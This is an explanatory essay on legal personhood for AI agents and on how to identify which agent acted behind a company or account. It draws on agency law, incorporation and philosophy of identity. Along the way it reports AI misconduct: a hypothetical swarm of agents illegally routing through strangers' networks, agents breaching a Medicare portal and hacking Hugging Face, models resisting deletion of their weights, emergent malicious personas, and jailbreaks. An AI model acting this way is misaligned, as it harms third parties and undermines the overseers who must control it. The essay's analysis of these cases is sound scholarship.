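# Legal personhood for AI systems and the problem of identifying the agent behind a company or account

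## Legal persons, AI agents and what stands in for them

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, for example by owning property, making contracts, or suing and being sued. Humans, companies, universities and states are all legal persons. A computer program is not a legal person. American agency law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little step-by-step human direction. People already use them to book travel, write and deploy software, and deal with customers. Someone who loses money through an AI agent needs a person or organization to claim against, but the agent has no body, address or fixed number of copies. Courts, banks and regulators therefore deal with something that stands in for it, such as the company that runs it, the account it runs under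 or the cryptographic key that approved a payment. Legal scholars disagree about whether to keep relying on these stand-ins, make the AI system itself a legal person, or design a new kind of company around it.

### A bundle of rights and duties

Lawyers have mostly treated personhood as all or nothing. On one common version of this view, whoever holds any legal right or duty is a person, and everything else is a thing. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Kurki (2023) calls this the Orthodox View and argues against it. Kurki compares personhood to ownership, describing it as a bundle of separate items that usually occur together but need not. The bundle includes protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, the power to make contracts without a representative, and responsibility under criminal law and tort law (the law of civil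 wrongs such as negligence).

An infant has only some of the rights and duties that make up legal personhood. She can own a house and sue through a guardian, but she cannot make a binding contract or be held criminally liable. Before the Civil War, US law treated slaves as non-persons for most purposes but still held them criminally liable. Some US states let owners leave money in trust for a pet, which on Kurki's reading gives the animal one element of legal personhood. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) makes a related distinction between legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties, and legal agency, the capacity to create them by one's own acts.

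If the elements of legal personhood can be separated, a legislature could grant AI systems some of them without granting all. For example, it could let a system own money from which victims can collect, but give it no protection against deletion. Kurki concedes that treating legal personhood as a bundle leaves its boundary vague, whereas the Orthodox View draws a fairly sharp one.

A natural person is a born human being. A juristic person is a legal person that is not a human being, and the standard example is a corporation. Kurki distinguishes the entity that has legal status from a "legal platform", the set of rights and duties attached to a name. Suppose Mary, a vet, sets up a one-person company called Mary Inc. for her practice. She can now sign contracts either as Mary or as Mary Inc. She can never transfer her legal identity as Mary, but she can sell Mary Inc., and the buyer will then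 act under the same company name, with the same debts and bank balance. A company's name therefore refers directly to a set of rights and duties, and only indirectly to whoever is using them.

### What incorporation does

Creating a company takes little more than a filing. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, any person, partnership, association or corporation may incorporate a company, wherever they are based. The certificate they file need not name the owners, but it must contain a name that the state can tell apart from others in its records, an address in Delaware with a registered agent there, a purpose ("any lawful act or activity" will do), details of the stock, and the name and mailing address of the incorporator.

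The company is a "body corporate" under its chosen name from the date of filing, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106. Commencement of corporate existence*. By default it lasts for ever, and it remains the same debtor and owner of its property even if its owners sell their shares and its entire staff leaves.

Incorporation also separates a company's property from its owners' property, which limits what the creditors of each can take from the other (Hansmann and Kraakman, *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, 2000). Suppose Mary Inc. has $20,000 and owes a drug supplier $50,000, while Mary owes her own bank on a personal loan. The supplier has first claim on the company's $20,000, and Mary's bank can at most take over her shares. But the supplier cannot take Mary's house to cover the missing $30,000. This protection is called limited liability, and it means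 that a company's owners normally lose no more than they put into it.

Hansmann and Kraakman consider limited liability "of distinctly secondary importance" beside the protection of the company's own assets from its owners' creditors, which they think contracts alone could not practicably create. But their argument concerns creditors who have a contract with the company. These creditors can inspect its finances or ask Mary for a personal guarantee before they deal with it, while a stranger whom the company's AI agent defrauds cannot. Limited liability may determine how much money the stranger can collect.

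Limited liability has exceptions. Delaware's statute leaves stockholders liable for "their own conduct or acts", and a company's certificate can make them liable for more. A court can also pierce the corporate veil, which means making owners pay the company's debts. The leading American example is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over pollution clean-up costs. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a parent company is not liable under the clean-up statute for its subsidiary's acts unless a court can pierce the veil, according to Mondaq's *environmental law bulletin*. That requires proof that the parent misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) summarised the ruling. The Court also held that a parent is directly liable if it operates the polluting plant itself. It sent the case back for further examination because one of the parent's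 directors of environmental affairs had "played a conspicuous part" in handling the plant's toxic risks. A claimant can therefore argue that the owner abused the company form or that it caused the harm itself, and the two arguments require different evidence.

Hansmann and Kraakman's list of standard legal entities includes corporations, limited liability companies, partnerships, cooperatives, nonprofit corporations, and private and charitable trusts. These differ in how well they protect their property from other people's creditors. For instance, a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally force a partnership at will into liquidation, but a shareholder's creditors normally cannot do this to a corporation.

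A broader term than "legal person" is useful when discussing AI agents. A legal vehicle is a company, trust, account or similar arrangement that an AI agent acts through and that others can identify. An account counts even though it is not a legal person and owns nothing itself.

### How a principal answers for an agent

A company can act only through others, and agency law determines when their acts count as the company's. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, an agency relationship arises when a person or organisation, the principal, agrees that an agent shall act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The agent's deals bind the principal if the agent has actual authority, meaning the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants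 the act done. They also bind the principal if the agent has apparent authority, meaning an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act, and that belief traces back to the principal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for new products. Her word alone would not satisfy the Restatement, but the fact that the bar made her its manager helps the distributor.

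An employer is also liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of the job, which excludes independent conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way. The employee is personally liable too, and in *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to have a comparable option against AI agents. An agent with authority to delegate may appoint a subagent, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The principal can end an agent's actual authority by notifying the agent. Apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized, so a distributor who hasn't heard that a bar dismissed its manager may still be able to hold the bar to a deal she made afterwards.

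### The layers of an AI agent

Computer scientists use "agent" differently from lawyers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a textbook definition in which a rational agent selects the action it should expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The definition does not require consent, loyalty or a principal. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law presumes one principal paired with one agent, while control over an AI system is layered.

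A business can still be liable for its software's mistakes. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused the discount and argued before a Canadian civil tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument, but nobody in that case doubted that the chatbot was Air Canada's.

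It is harder to be sure what the agent is when a system is made of parts that can change separately. An AI model is made up of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly, and the same weights can run on many machines at once, as Hao and Ho (2026) point out in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions and conversation or memory. Ending an instance does not change the weights. Arbel and colleagues note that even a single conversation can move between computer chips around the world, so an instance need not run in one place.

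An agent's instructions include the user's request and a "system prompt", standing text from the provider or the business deploying the model. Memory of earlier work is often kept in files outside the model's weights. Software loads passages from these files into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), an agent can therefore keep its individual history when its underlying model changes, although the new model may use that history differently.

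*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes a working example, an agent called Ada that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so software supplies it each time with relevant memories and an identity file, the Card, which contains eleven written values and a fixed sentence about who Ada is. None of this changes the model's weights, so Ada's designers could in principle move the same files to another company's model, though it is harder to know whether the result would still behave like Ada.

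A model by itself only produces output. Ordinary software around it turns some of that output into action by giving the model tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. This software also holds or fetches the agent's credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates showing that their holder may act for a named account or company. *Autoreflection* (2026), which discusses the OpenClaw agent framework, describes agents as operational situations made up of readable files, a context window, credentials, constraints, tools and a language model. The model may run on the user's machine or in the cloud, or shift between the two.

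Many agents are also groups, in which one instance, the orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents. Desai and Riedl cite Microsoft's Magentic-One, whose orchestrator manages separate agents for browsing the web, handling files, writing code and operating a computer terminal. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model that could direct up to 100 sub-agents. Members of a group may run on models from different companies, and some last only minutes, which is one reason there are rival ways of counting how many agents acted.

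### What outsiders see

A supplier or a court sees very little of the system behind an AI agent. It can usually find a company on a public register, or a customer's account with the AI provider, which can link the agent's activity to whoever opened the account or pays the bill. If money has moved, there may also be a bank account. Banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, which, as Arbel and colleagues explain, tie transactions to identifiable persons to detect fraud and money laundering. A cryptocurrency wallet can exist without any such check, and whoever has its private key controls the funds. Credentials have a similar weakness, because a valid key shows only that the software presenting it has the key, not that the same instance, or even the same model, presented it yesterday.

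In a variation on the earlier example, Mary lets an AI agent do the ordering for Mary Inc. In March she replaces its model with a competitor's and keeps the memory files. At the end of each month, twelve instances of the agent run at once with the same payment key. The company's register entry, its bank account and its supplier's records look the same as they did in February. Mary then sells the company, keeps a copy of the files, and sets the agent to work for a new business under another name. The register still shows one continuous company, and the new business appears to have no history.

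A case like hers raises three questions. The first is whether the AI agent is the weights, an instance, the memory files or the whole arrangement. The second is whether the stand-in identifies that agent or only a human or company that is responsible for it. The third is whether, when the law acts on the stand-in by collecting a debt from the company, fining it or ordering it to close, anybody gets paid and the agent stops.

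## Why it is hard to say which AI agent acted

Arbel and colleagues begin *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. The Claude app offers to speed up a household's slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". Claude 6.1-Agent then starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and surveys nearby access points, while Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the copies. After twenty minutes Alexa reports that the connection can be 60% better. Three months later two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been going online through other people's access points, including a defense contractor's. They say this is a felony.

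The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-powered network mapping service, and fed data back to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out the new configuration together. An AI that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorized one of the routes, and nobody will say whose it was. MeshBoost claims its AIs only relay data from users. The Qwen agents shut down months ago.

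The number of AI agents that took part in an action depends on what counts as one agent. Philosophers call deciding this, and deciding what makes something the same agent later, a problem of individuation.

| Unit | Agents in the story |
|---|---|
| Weights | At least three (Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen), and more if Alexa, MeshBoost or the unclaimed Claude runs on different weights |
| Instance | More than twenty, eighteen of them the original Claude and its copies |
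| Conversation | As few as one if all the agents work from a single shared record, more than twenty if each keeps its own |
| Provider | Five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Amazon and MeshBoost |
| Shared goal | One if every agent was only trying to improve the connection, two or more if some had another aim |

The last total depends on facts the householder doesn't have. Arbel and colleagues also give a version in which a criminal tricks one instance of GPT-7 into building a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. Counting by shared goal now gives two agents, one guilty and one duped, but the householder's records might look much the same as before.

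Someone who just wants a human to sue only needs to trace each act to the person or company behind it, not to know how many AI agents there are. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. The number of agents matters when the goal is to fine or restrict the AI agent itself, because a penalty on the wrong thing won't change what the agent does. Penalizing the right agent requires thick identity, a boundary around an agent whose parts share a stable set of goals.

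### Weights, instances and conversations

Weights are the easiest of these units to check, because two files of numbers either match or differ. Lawmakers also tend to count AI systems by their weights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when one model runs as millions of instances.

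Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks which of these things a user is talking to, and rules out the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize the reasons. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, and unlike a running copy, it does not change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and aims fits it. This last reason matters most to a court, because the same weights can serve a fraudster and the victim at the same time under different instructions, and a penalty on "Claude 6.1" would fall on every customer's agent.

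Counting by instance avoids that problem. Philosophers speak of a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever chips it uses. An instance can't be identified with a particular chip, because it can move between chips and a single chip often handles many customers' conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin defend this unit, the instance, by looking at how the models work. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later ones, which links the later tokens to the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's best, predicting a token that follows 100 others uses 64,000 of these links (8 attention heads, times 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Some of the links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for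 a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude had begun the line, and it steered the words that followed. So an instance can contain both the plan and the act that carries it out, which is roughly what a court looks for when it asks who did something on purpose.

The home-network story shows the weakness of counting each instance as a separate agent. Seventeen copies working on one plan would count as seventeen agents, most of which finished within minutes. Penalizing any one of them would achieve very little.

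Chalmers prefers to count agents by thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. A provider can switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be dealing with the same interlocutor. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though computers around the world take turns running it. The thread is also what a customer remembers, and it usually leaves a record. But much of an agent's work spans more than one conversation. By this count, if the householder opened a new chat to ask what had gone wrong, the Claude that investigated was a different agent from the one that did the job.

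The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nobody persists through the conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) describe his argument that several models may help simulate one character, so there is no continuing mind behind it. Birch compares the chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Each doctor reads the notes, but that doesn't make them the same person. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that doctors have different brains and histories, whereas each step of a chat normally combines the same weights with the same transcript. The dispute matters a great deal for whether an AI system could have welfare, but less for liability, since a patient harmed by one of the doctors can still complain to the clinic.

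### Providers and shared goals

Counting agents by provider at least leads to a company with a name and an address. It can also help predict behavior, but not reliably. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models from seven providers that played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Knowing that an agent runs on a Google model therefore does little to predict whether it will cooperate.

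It is also unclear who the provider is. Anyone can download an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen and run it without telling the company. According to Arbel and colleagues, Amazon's Alexa runs on a custom build of Anthropic's Claude.

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI agents by their shared goals. They start from an idea they trace to John Locke, that mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other, and with no others, in the way that mental states do. Mary's belief that it is raining combines with her wish to stay dry, so she takes an umbrella, but it does not combine with her neighbor's wish to stay dry. By the same test, copies of Claude that pool what they learn and act on a common plan are one agent, and so are models from different companies that do the same. The group only has to behave as if it were pursuing goals, and does not have to be conscious.

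Chalmers uses a similarly modest idea, the quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. He accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that the concept is too broad to be informative. It is also hard to count agents with this test, because several overlapping systems can pass it. A single Claude copy may qualify, but so may all eighteen together, or the eighteen plus the Qwen agents.

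Goals can also change within one instance. Models adopt a persona, a character with fairly stable traits, and Beckmann and Butlin collect evidence that some personas have their own mechanisms inside the model. Dunefsky and Cohan trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all the files in a folder. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and named Hitler as someone it would invite to dinner. Gilg and colleagues found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favors a task. In the ordinary assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing.

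Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously two more candidates for the agent. One is an instance for as long as it keeps one persona, and the other is a persona wherever the model adopts it. On either view, if a user talks an agent out of its safeguards ("jailbreaks" it) halfway through a job, a second agent may then be acting through the same account.

### Where counting breaks down

Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties, beginning with swarms. The original Claude and its copies start with the same weights, but minutes later each has its own task and its own record of what it has found. Whether they still share one set of beliefs depends on what they pass on to each other. Suppose one copy noticed that an access point belonged to a defense contractor and did not report it. It is hard to say whether "the agent" had that information.

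Agents built by different companies can work together as closely as copies of one model can, which adds to the problem. The Qwen agents in the story are so limited that Arbel and colleagues wonder whether to regard them as appendages of some combination of Claude and GPT. If so, the agent has parts from several developers, and possibly none of them has a record of the whole agent.

An AI agent might start on Claude 6.1, then gradually receive updated weights, a new system prompt and a new conversation history. Whether it is still the same agent is unclear, as with the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues concede that psychological continuity alone does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

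Beckmann and Butlin do think that one mind ends and another begins when the model changes, whereas Chalmers counts a single thread. A new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it rereads the transcript and forms its own. If the switch comes just after the words "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" is lost, and the new model may settle on "habit". Moving the same model to another server is different, because it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states. So when Mary replaced her ordering agent's model in March and kept its memory files, she got a new agent on Beckmann and Butlin's view but kept the old one on Chalmers's. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* describes a hypothetical reply in which two companies' models write alternate tokens. Its author expects the reply would still make sense, though no single model would have written it.

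Agents also differ in how long they last. Some run for years, but the Qwen agents existed only for a short job, and by the time the FBI arrived there was nothing left to question or restrict. A rule written for long-running agents would not cover them, and requiring every short-lived instance to register would produce a vast list of agents that no longer exist.

Someone copying an AI agent can copy only its weights, its weights and instructions, or its entire history as well. A complete copy raises a problem that philosophers have long discussed through imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. Suppose the law allowed AI agents to owe money, and an agent that owed a supplier $5,000 was copied in full. Both resulting agents would have a record of promising to pay. They could not both be the original, because they would then be a single agent, and there are two.

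Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, used such cases to argue that what matters in survival is mental continuity, which each copy has, rather than identity. David Lewis tried to keep identity as what matters by holding that a case of division involves two people from the start, who share everything up to the split. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share their first stretch and then fork. In *Survival and Identity*, Lewis also allowed that people could count one person before the split for everyday purposes.

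On either account, the two copies have equally good claims to be the debtor, and neither account determines whether each copy owes the full $5,000, each owes half, or they owe it jointly. A legislature or a contract would have to settle that. If the debtor is a company, the question doesn't arise, because copying the company's agent does not copy the company.

The sixth difficulty is that AI agents are hard to observe. Anyone with a model's weights can look at the numbers, but researchers can interpret only a small part of what those numbers do. Behavior is also an unreliable guide, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals or act differently while pursuing the same one. People who might be liable have reason to make their agents hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues consider it millions of times easier to start a new instance of a model than to steal a human identity.

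### When copies are allies and when they are rivals

Two copies of an AI system can have the same goal, word for word, and still pursue different outcomes. This happens when the goal refers to the agent that has it, which philosophers call an indexical goal. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not get what she wants when her friend climbs it. Likewise, Arbel and colleagues suggest that a system trained to be helpful may have the goal that the user gets help, or the goal that it provides the help itself.

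Suppose two copies of Mary's ordering agent are negotiating with drug suppliers. If each copy's goal is for Mary Inc. to pay the lowest price, a good deal by either copy satisfies both. They have good reason to share information, and one can give its budget to the other without loss. But if each copy wants to be the one that finds the lowest price, they are competitors, and a copy may keep a good offer to itself. Their weights and instructions could be identical in both cases. The only difference might be how the model interprets the word "you" in "you should find the lowest price".

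Arbel and colleagues illustrate the legal consequences with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty all her money before a victim can claim it. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

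Some evidence on how models behave toward their own copies comes from an artificial game played by older models. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave two models 10 points each in each of 20 rounds. Each model chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the two split it equally. If both gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the first ended with 8 and the second with 18. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in these two-player games.

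The label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when told to put collective welfare first, and more when told to maximize their own payoff. The differences were smaller after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing. In another experiment, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together. When told to seek mutual benefit, they gave up to 2.5 points more if they knew they were playing themselves. Many of the comparisons were not statistically significant, and the models played only for points. Still, the results do not support the assumption that copies will reliably side with each other.

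### What models identify with

Whether a self-referring goal makes copies into rivals depends on what the model thinks it is. Hao and Ho tested how easily training can change this. They trained separate versions of five open models, each to identify with one of five things: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model is, and filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

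They then gave the models hypothetical decisions. One scenario involved an identical deployment, meaning a second running system with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. The table shows the average percentage of responses across the five models.

| The model identifies with | Identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Approves a copy of itself |
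|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no added training) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Before this training, the models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves. Afterward, those that identified with something copyable usually did, and most accepted being replaced by a copy. Those that identified with their running instance rejected nearly any replacement. The models also became more protective of whatever they identified with. Versions that identified with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, while the corresponding rise for versions that identified with their goal was only 8 points.

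The models were answering multiple-choice questions and had no tools to act on their choices, so an agent with a bank account might behave differently. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. But the effect was strikingly large for so little training. It also bears on a proposal by Dung and Register, mentioned by Beckmann and Butlin, that the boundaries of an AI individual should reflect the system's concern for its own welfare, if it has any. If a court drew the boundary around whatever an agent identifies with, the company that trained the agent could move that boundary. For example, the company could train each copy to regard the others as strangers, then argue that a penalty on one should not apply to the rest.

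A model's account of which system it is can be wrong too. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a false identity in the system prompt. Models told they were Claude typically showed a stronger preference for Claude, and the more confidently a model accepted the identity, the stronger the preference. The researchers note that the models may instead have been easier to convince because they already favored Claude. Either way, a line of text can lead a model to give the wrong name, so the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" is weak evidence of what authorized the route in the home-network story.

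### Where the company and the agent come apart

Courts would have little trouble with any of this if each AI agent had a single company or account of its own and always kept it. The match between agents and their companies or accounts can fail in four ways.

One agent may be behind several companies or accounts. For example, a group of AI copies with a common goal might run three online shops, each with its own company and bank account. If a customer wins a judgment against one shop, the copies could move its stock and cash to the other two before she can collect. The transfers would look like trade between three businesses, but the copies would be doing what Anna did when she gave her money to Betty.

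Several agents also sometimes act through one company or account. For example, a property company might use one agent to find tenants and another, from a different provider, to arrange repairs, both through the same account. Suppose the repairs agent cancels an urgent job to stay within its budget, and a tenant is hurt. If a court fines the company, both agents have less money to work with, although the agent that finds tenants had nothing to do with the injury and could not prevent another one.

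A company or account can keep operating after the AI agent running it is replaced, just as a company can after its staff leave. Suppose a haulage company's agent overloads its trucks in May. In June the owner installs a new model with new instructions and an empty memory, and in July the state suspends the company's license for the overloading. The owner may learn something from the suspension, but it restrains the new agent, which has never overloaded a truck.

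An AI agent can also outlast the company it operates through. Suppose a court dissolves an investment firm because its agent misled clients about their losses. If someone has kept the agent's weights, instructions and memory files, the same agent can be advising clients that afternoon through a newly registered firm with no complaints on record.

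## The case for holding only people and human-run companies responsible

Many legal scholars think courts don't need to identify the AI agent. On this view, a person or a human-run organization should answer for every action an AI system takes. In the haulage example, the state suspended a company's license after the owner had replaced the agent that overloaded its trucks. The penalty still falls on the right party, because the owner let software plan the loads and didn't check them. Replacing the agent matters no more than replacing a human dispatcher would, and nobody has to decide whether one AI agent planned the loads or twelve did.

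The main argument for this view is that humans decide whether to build an agent, what to let it do and when to switch it off. The threat of damages or prison can also deter humans, whereas nobody knows how to deter an AI system this way. Thin identity, which links an AI's actions to the person or company behind it, is therefore enough, provided someone can establish that link. This isn't always easy. In the home-network story, nobody would say whose Claude had authorized one of the routes.

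The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin set out an early version of this argument in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017). His laws impose duties on the people and companies that use robots, rather than on the robots themselves, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws did. For example, a company owes loyalty and care to its customers, and must not impose the harms of its algorithms on strangers, just as a factory must not pollute its neighbors' air. Balkin also warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a program contains a little person with good or bad intentions.

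Making the AI system a legal person could even leave victims worse off. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) applies the idea to a self-driving car. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". A legislature could require the car to carry insurance, but the manufacturer or owner would have to pay the premiums, and the law can require them to insure the car without making it a person.

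Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems personhood, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Chesterman would accept special corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and followed the usual rules for companies. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, are more hostile to giving AI systems legal status. They think the closest analogy to robot rights is corporate rights, which they blame for weakening workers, consumers and voters. They expect robot rights to protect the companies that make AI from accountability.

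Some companies already try to deny responsibility for what their systems do. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Schneier (2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Florida by the mother of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that product-liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Schneier proposes treating words no person chose as a product and holding the company that built the model responsible for them.

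People who agree that a human or company should be held responsible for what an AI system does can still disagree about which one. Schneier chooses the developer, while others would choose the business that deployed the system or the user who gave it the task.

### Contracts, chatbots and inventions

American contract law has treated a program's acts as those of the person using it for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it "was the act of the person", and the drafters' official comments include the acts of the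 person's electronic agent. Chesterman cites the Act as evidence that AI systems can take part in commerce without being persons.

If Mary's ordering agent buys 40 boxes of antibiotics from a supplier's sales agent while Mary and the supplier's staff are asleep, Mary Inc. and the supplier have a contract, regardless of how many instances were running. If a thief had used Mary's payment key, section 9 would let her argue that the order was not her act. Either side could present any kind of evidence, including how well the security procedure works.

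The case would be harder if Mary's own agent ordered 4,000 boxes by mistake. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously. In their comments, they left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case reached a similar result for bad advice. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could pay full price and claim a bereavement discount later. According to *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and had to answer for itself. The tribunal member found this "remarkable" and ordered Air Canada to pay. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care over the information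 on its website and did not need to decide what the chatbot was.

That decision, from 2024, is a weak precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a few hundred dollars. The case was also easy, since the chatbot was on the airline's own website. A company that supplies AI software to other businesses is further from the harm, but it may still be held responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was Workday, a human-run company, rather than its software.

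Patent offices and courts have also refused to recognize AI systems as inventors. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents around the world and named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) lists refusals in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland, all on the ground that only a natural person can be an inventor. Brensing, who campaigns for AI personhood, objects that this reasoning assumes AI systems cannot have legal status. But the courts were interpreting laws that legislatures had written with human inventors in mind, and they did not have to decide whether those laws were wise.

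The DABUS refusals also show a limit to tracing everything back to humans. Thaler insisted that DABUS, not he, had made the inventions, so rejecting DABUS as the inventor did not identify a human one. An injury caused by a machine is usually easier to trace to a human, because somebody built, sold or switched on the machine.

### When no human chose the act

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

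Tracing the breach to OpenAI gave the government a company to question, and nobody had to count instances of the agent first. It did not settle whether anyone at OpenAI had been careless, or what would keep a similar agent from doing the same thing. The three-month delay is also a problem for holding people responsible, because victims can't ask who was behind a breach they don't know about.

In a second incident, in July, an OpenAI model hacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what Schneier calls a poorly controlled experiment. He points out that no person at OpenAI explicitly chose to break into a server. California sued over the incident on November 16. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary of the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the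 public about safety. These allegations are about what OpenAI knew and did, so a court could decide them without determining which agent, or how many agents, broke in.

OpenAI may well have been able to foresee the danger, but other defendants may not have been. A person is normally liable for negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen, and the appeal of AI agents is that they find ways of doing things that their users did not think of. The law professor Ryan Calo gives an example in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). A hybrid car's designers let it experiment with ways to save fuel. It learns that it runs most efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage to charge up, which the designers did not expect. The fumes kill the family in the house.

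Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system causes serious harm and nobody seems to be at fault. Brensing accepts that holding developers, operators or owners responsible works as long as humans have real control, even if it is indirect. But Brensing argues that as agents come to pursue goals and adapt on their own, responsibility becomes a formality because it falls on people who did not make the decision.

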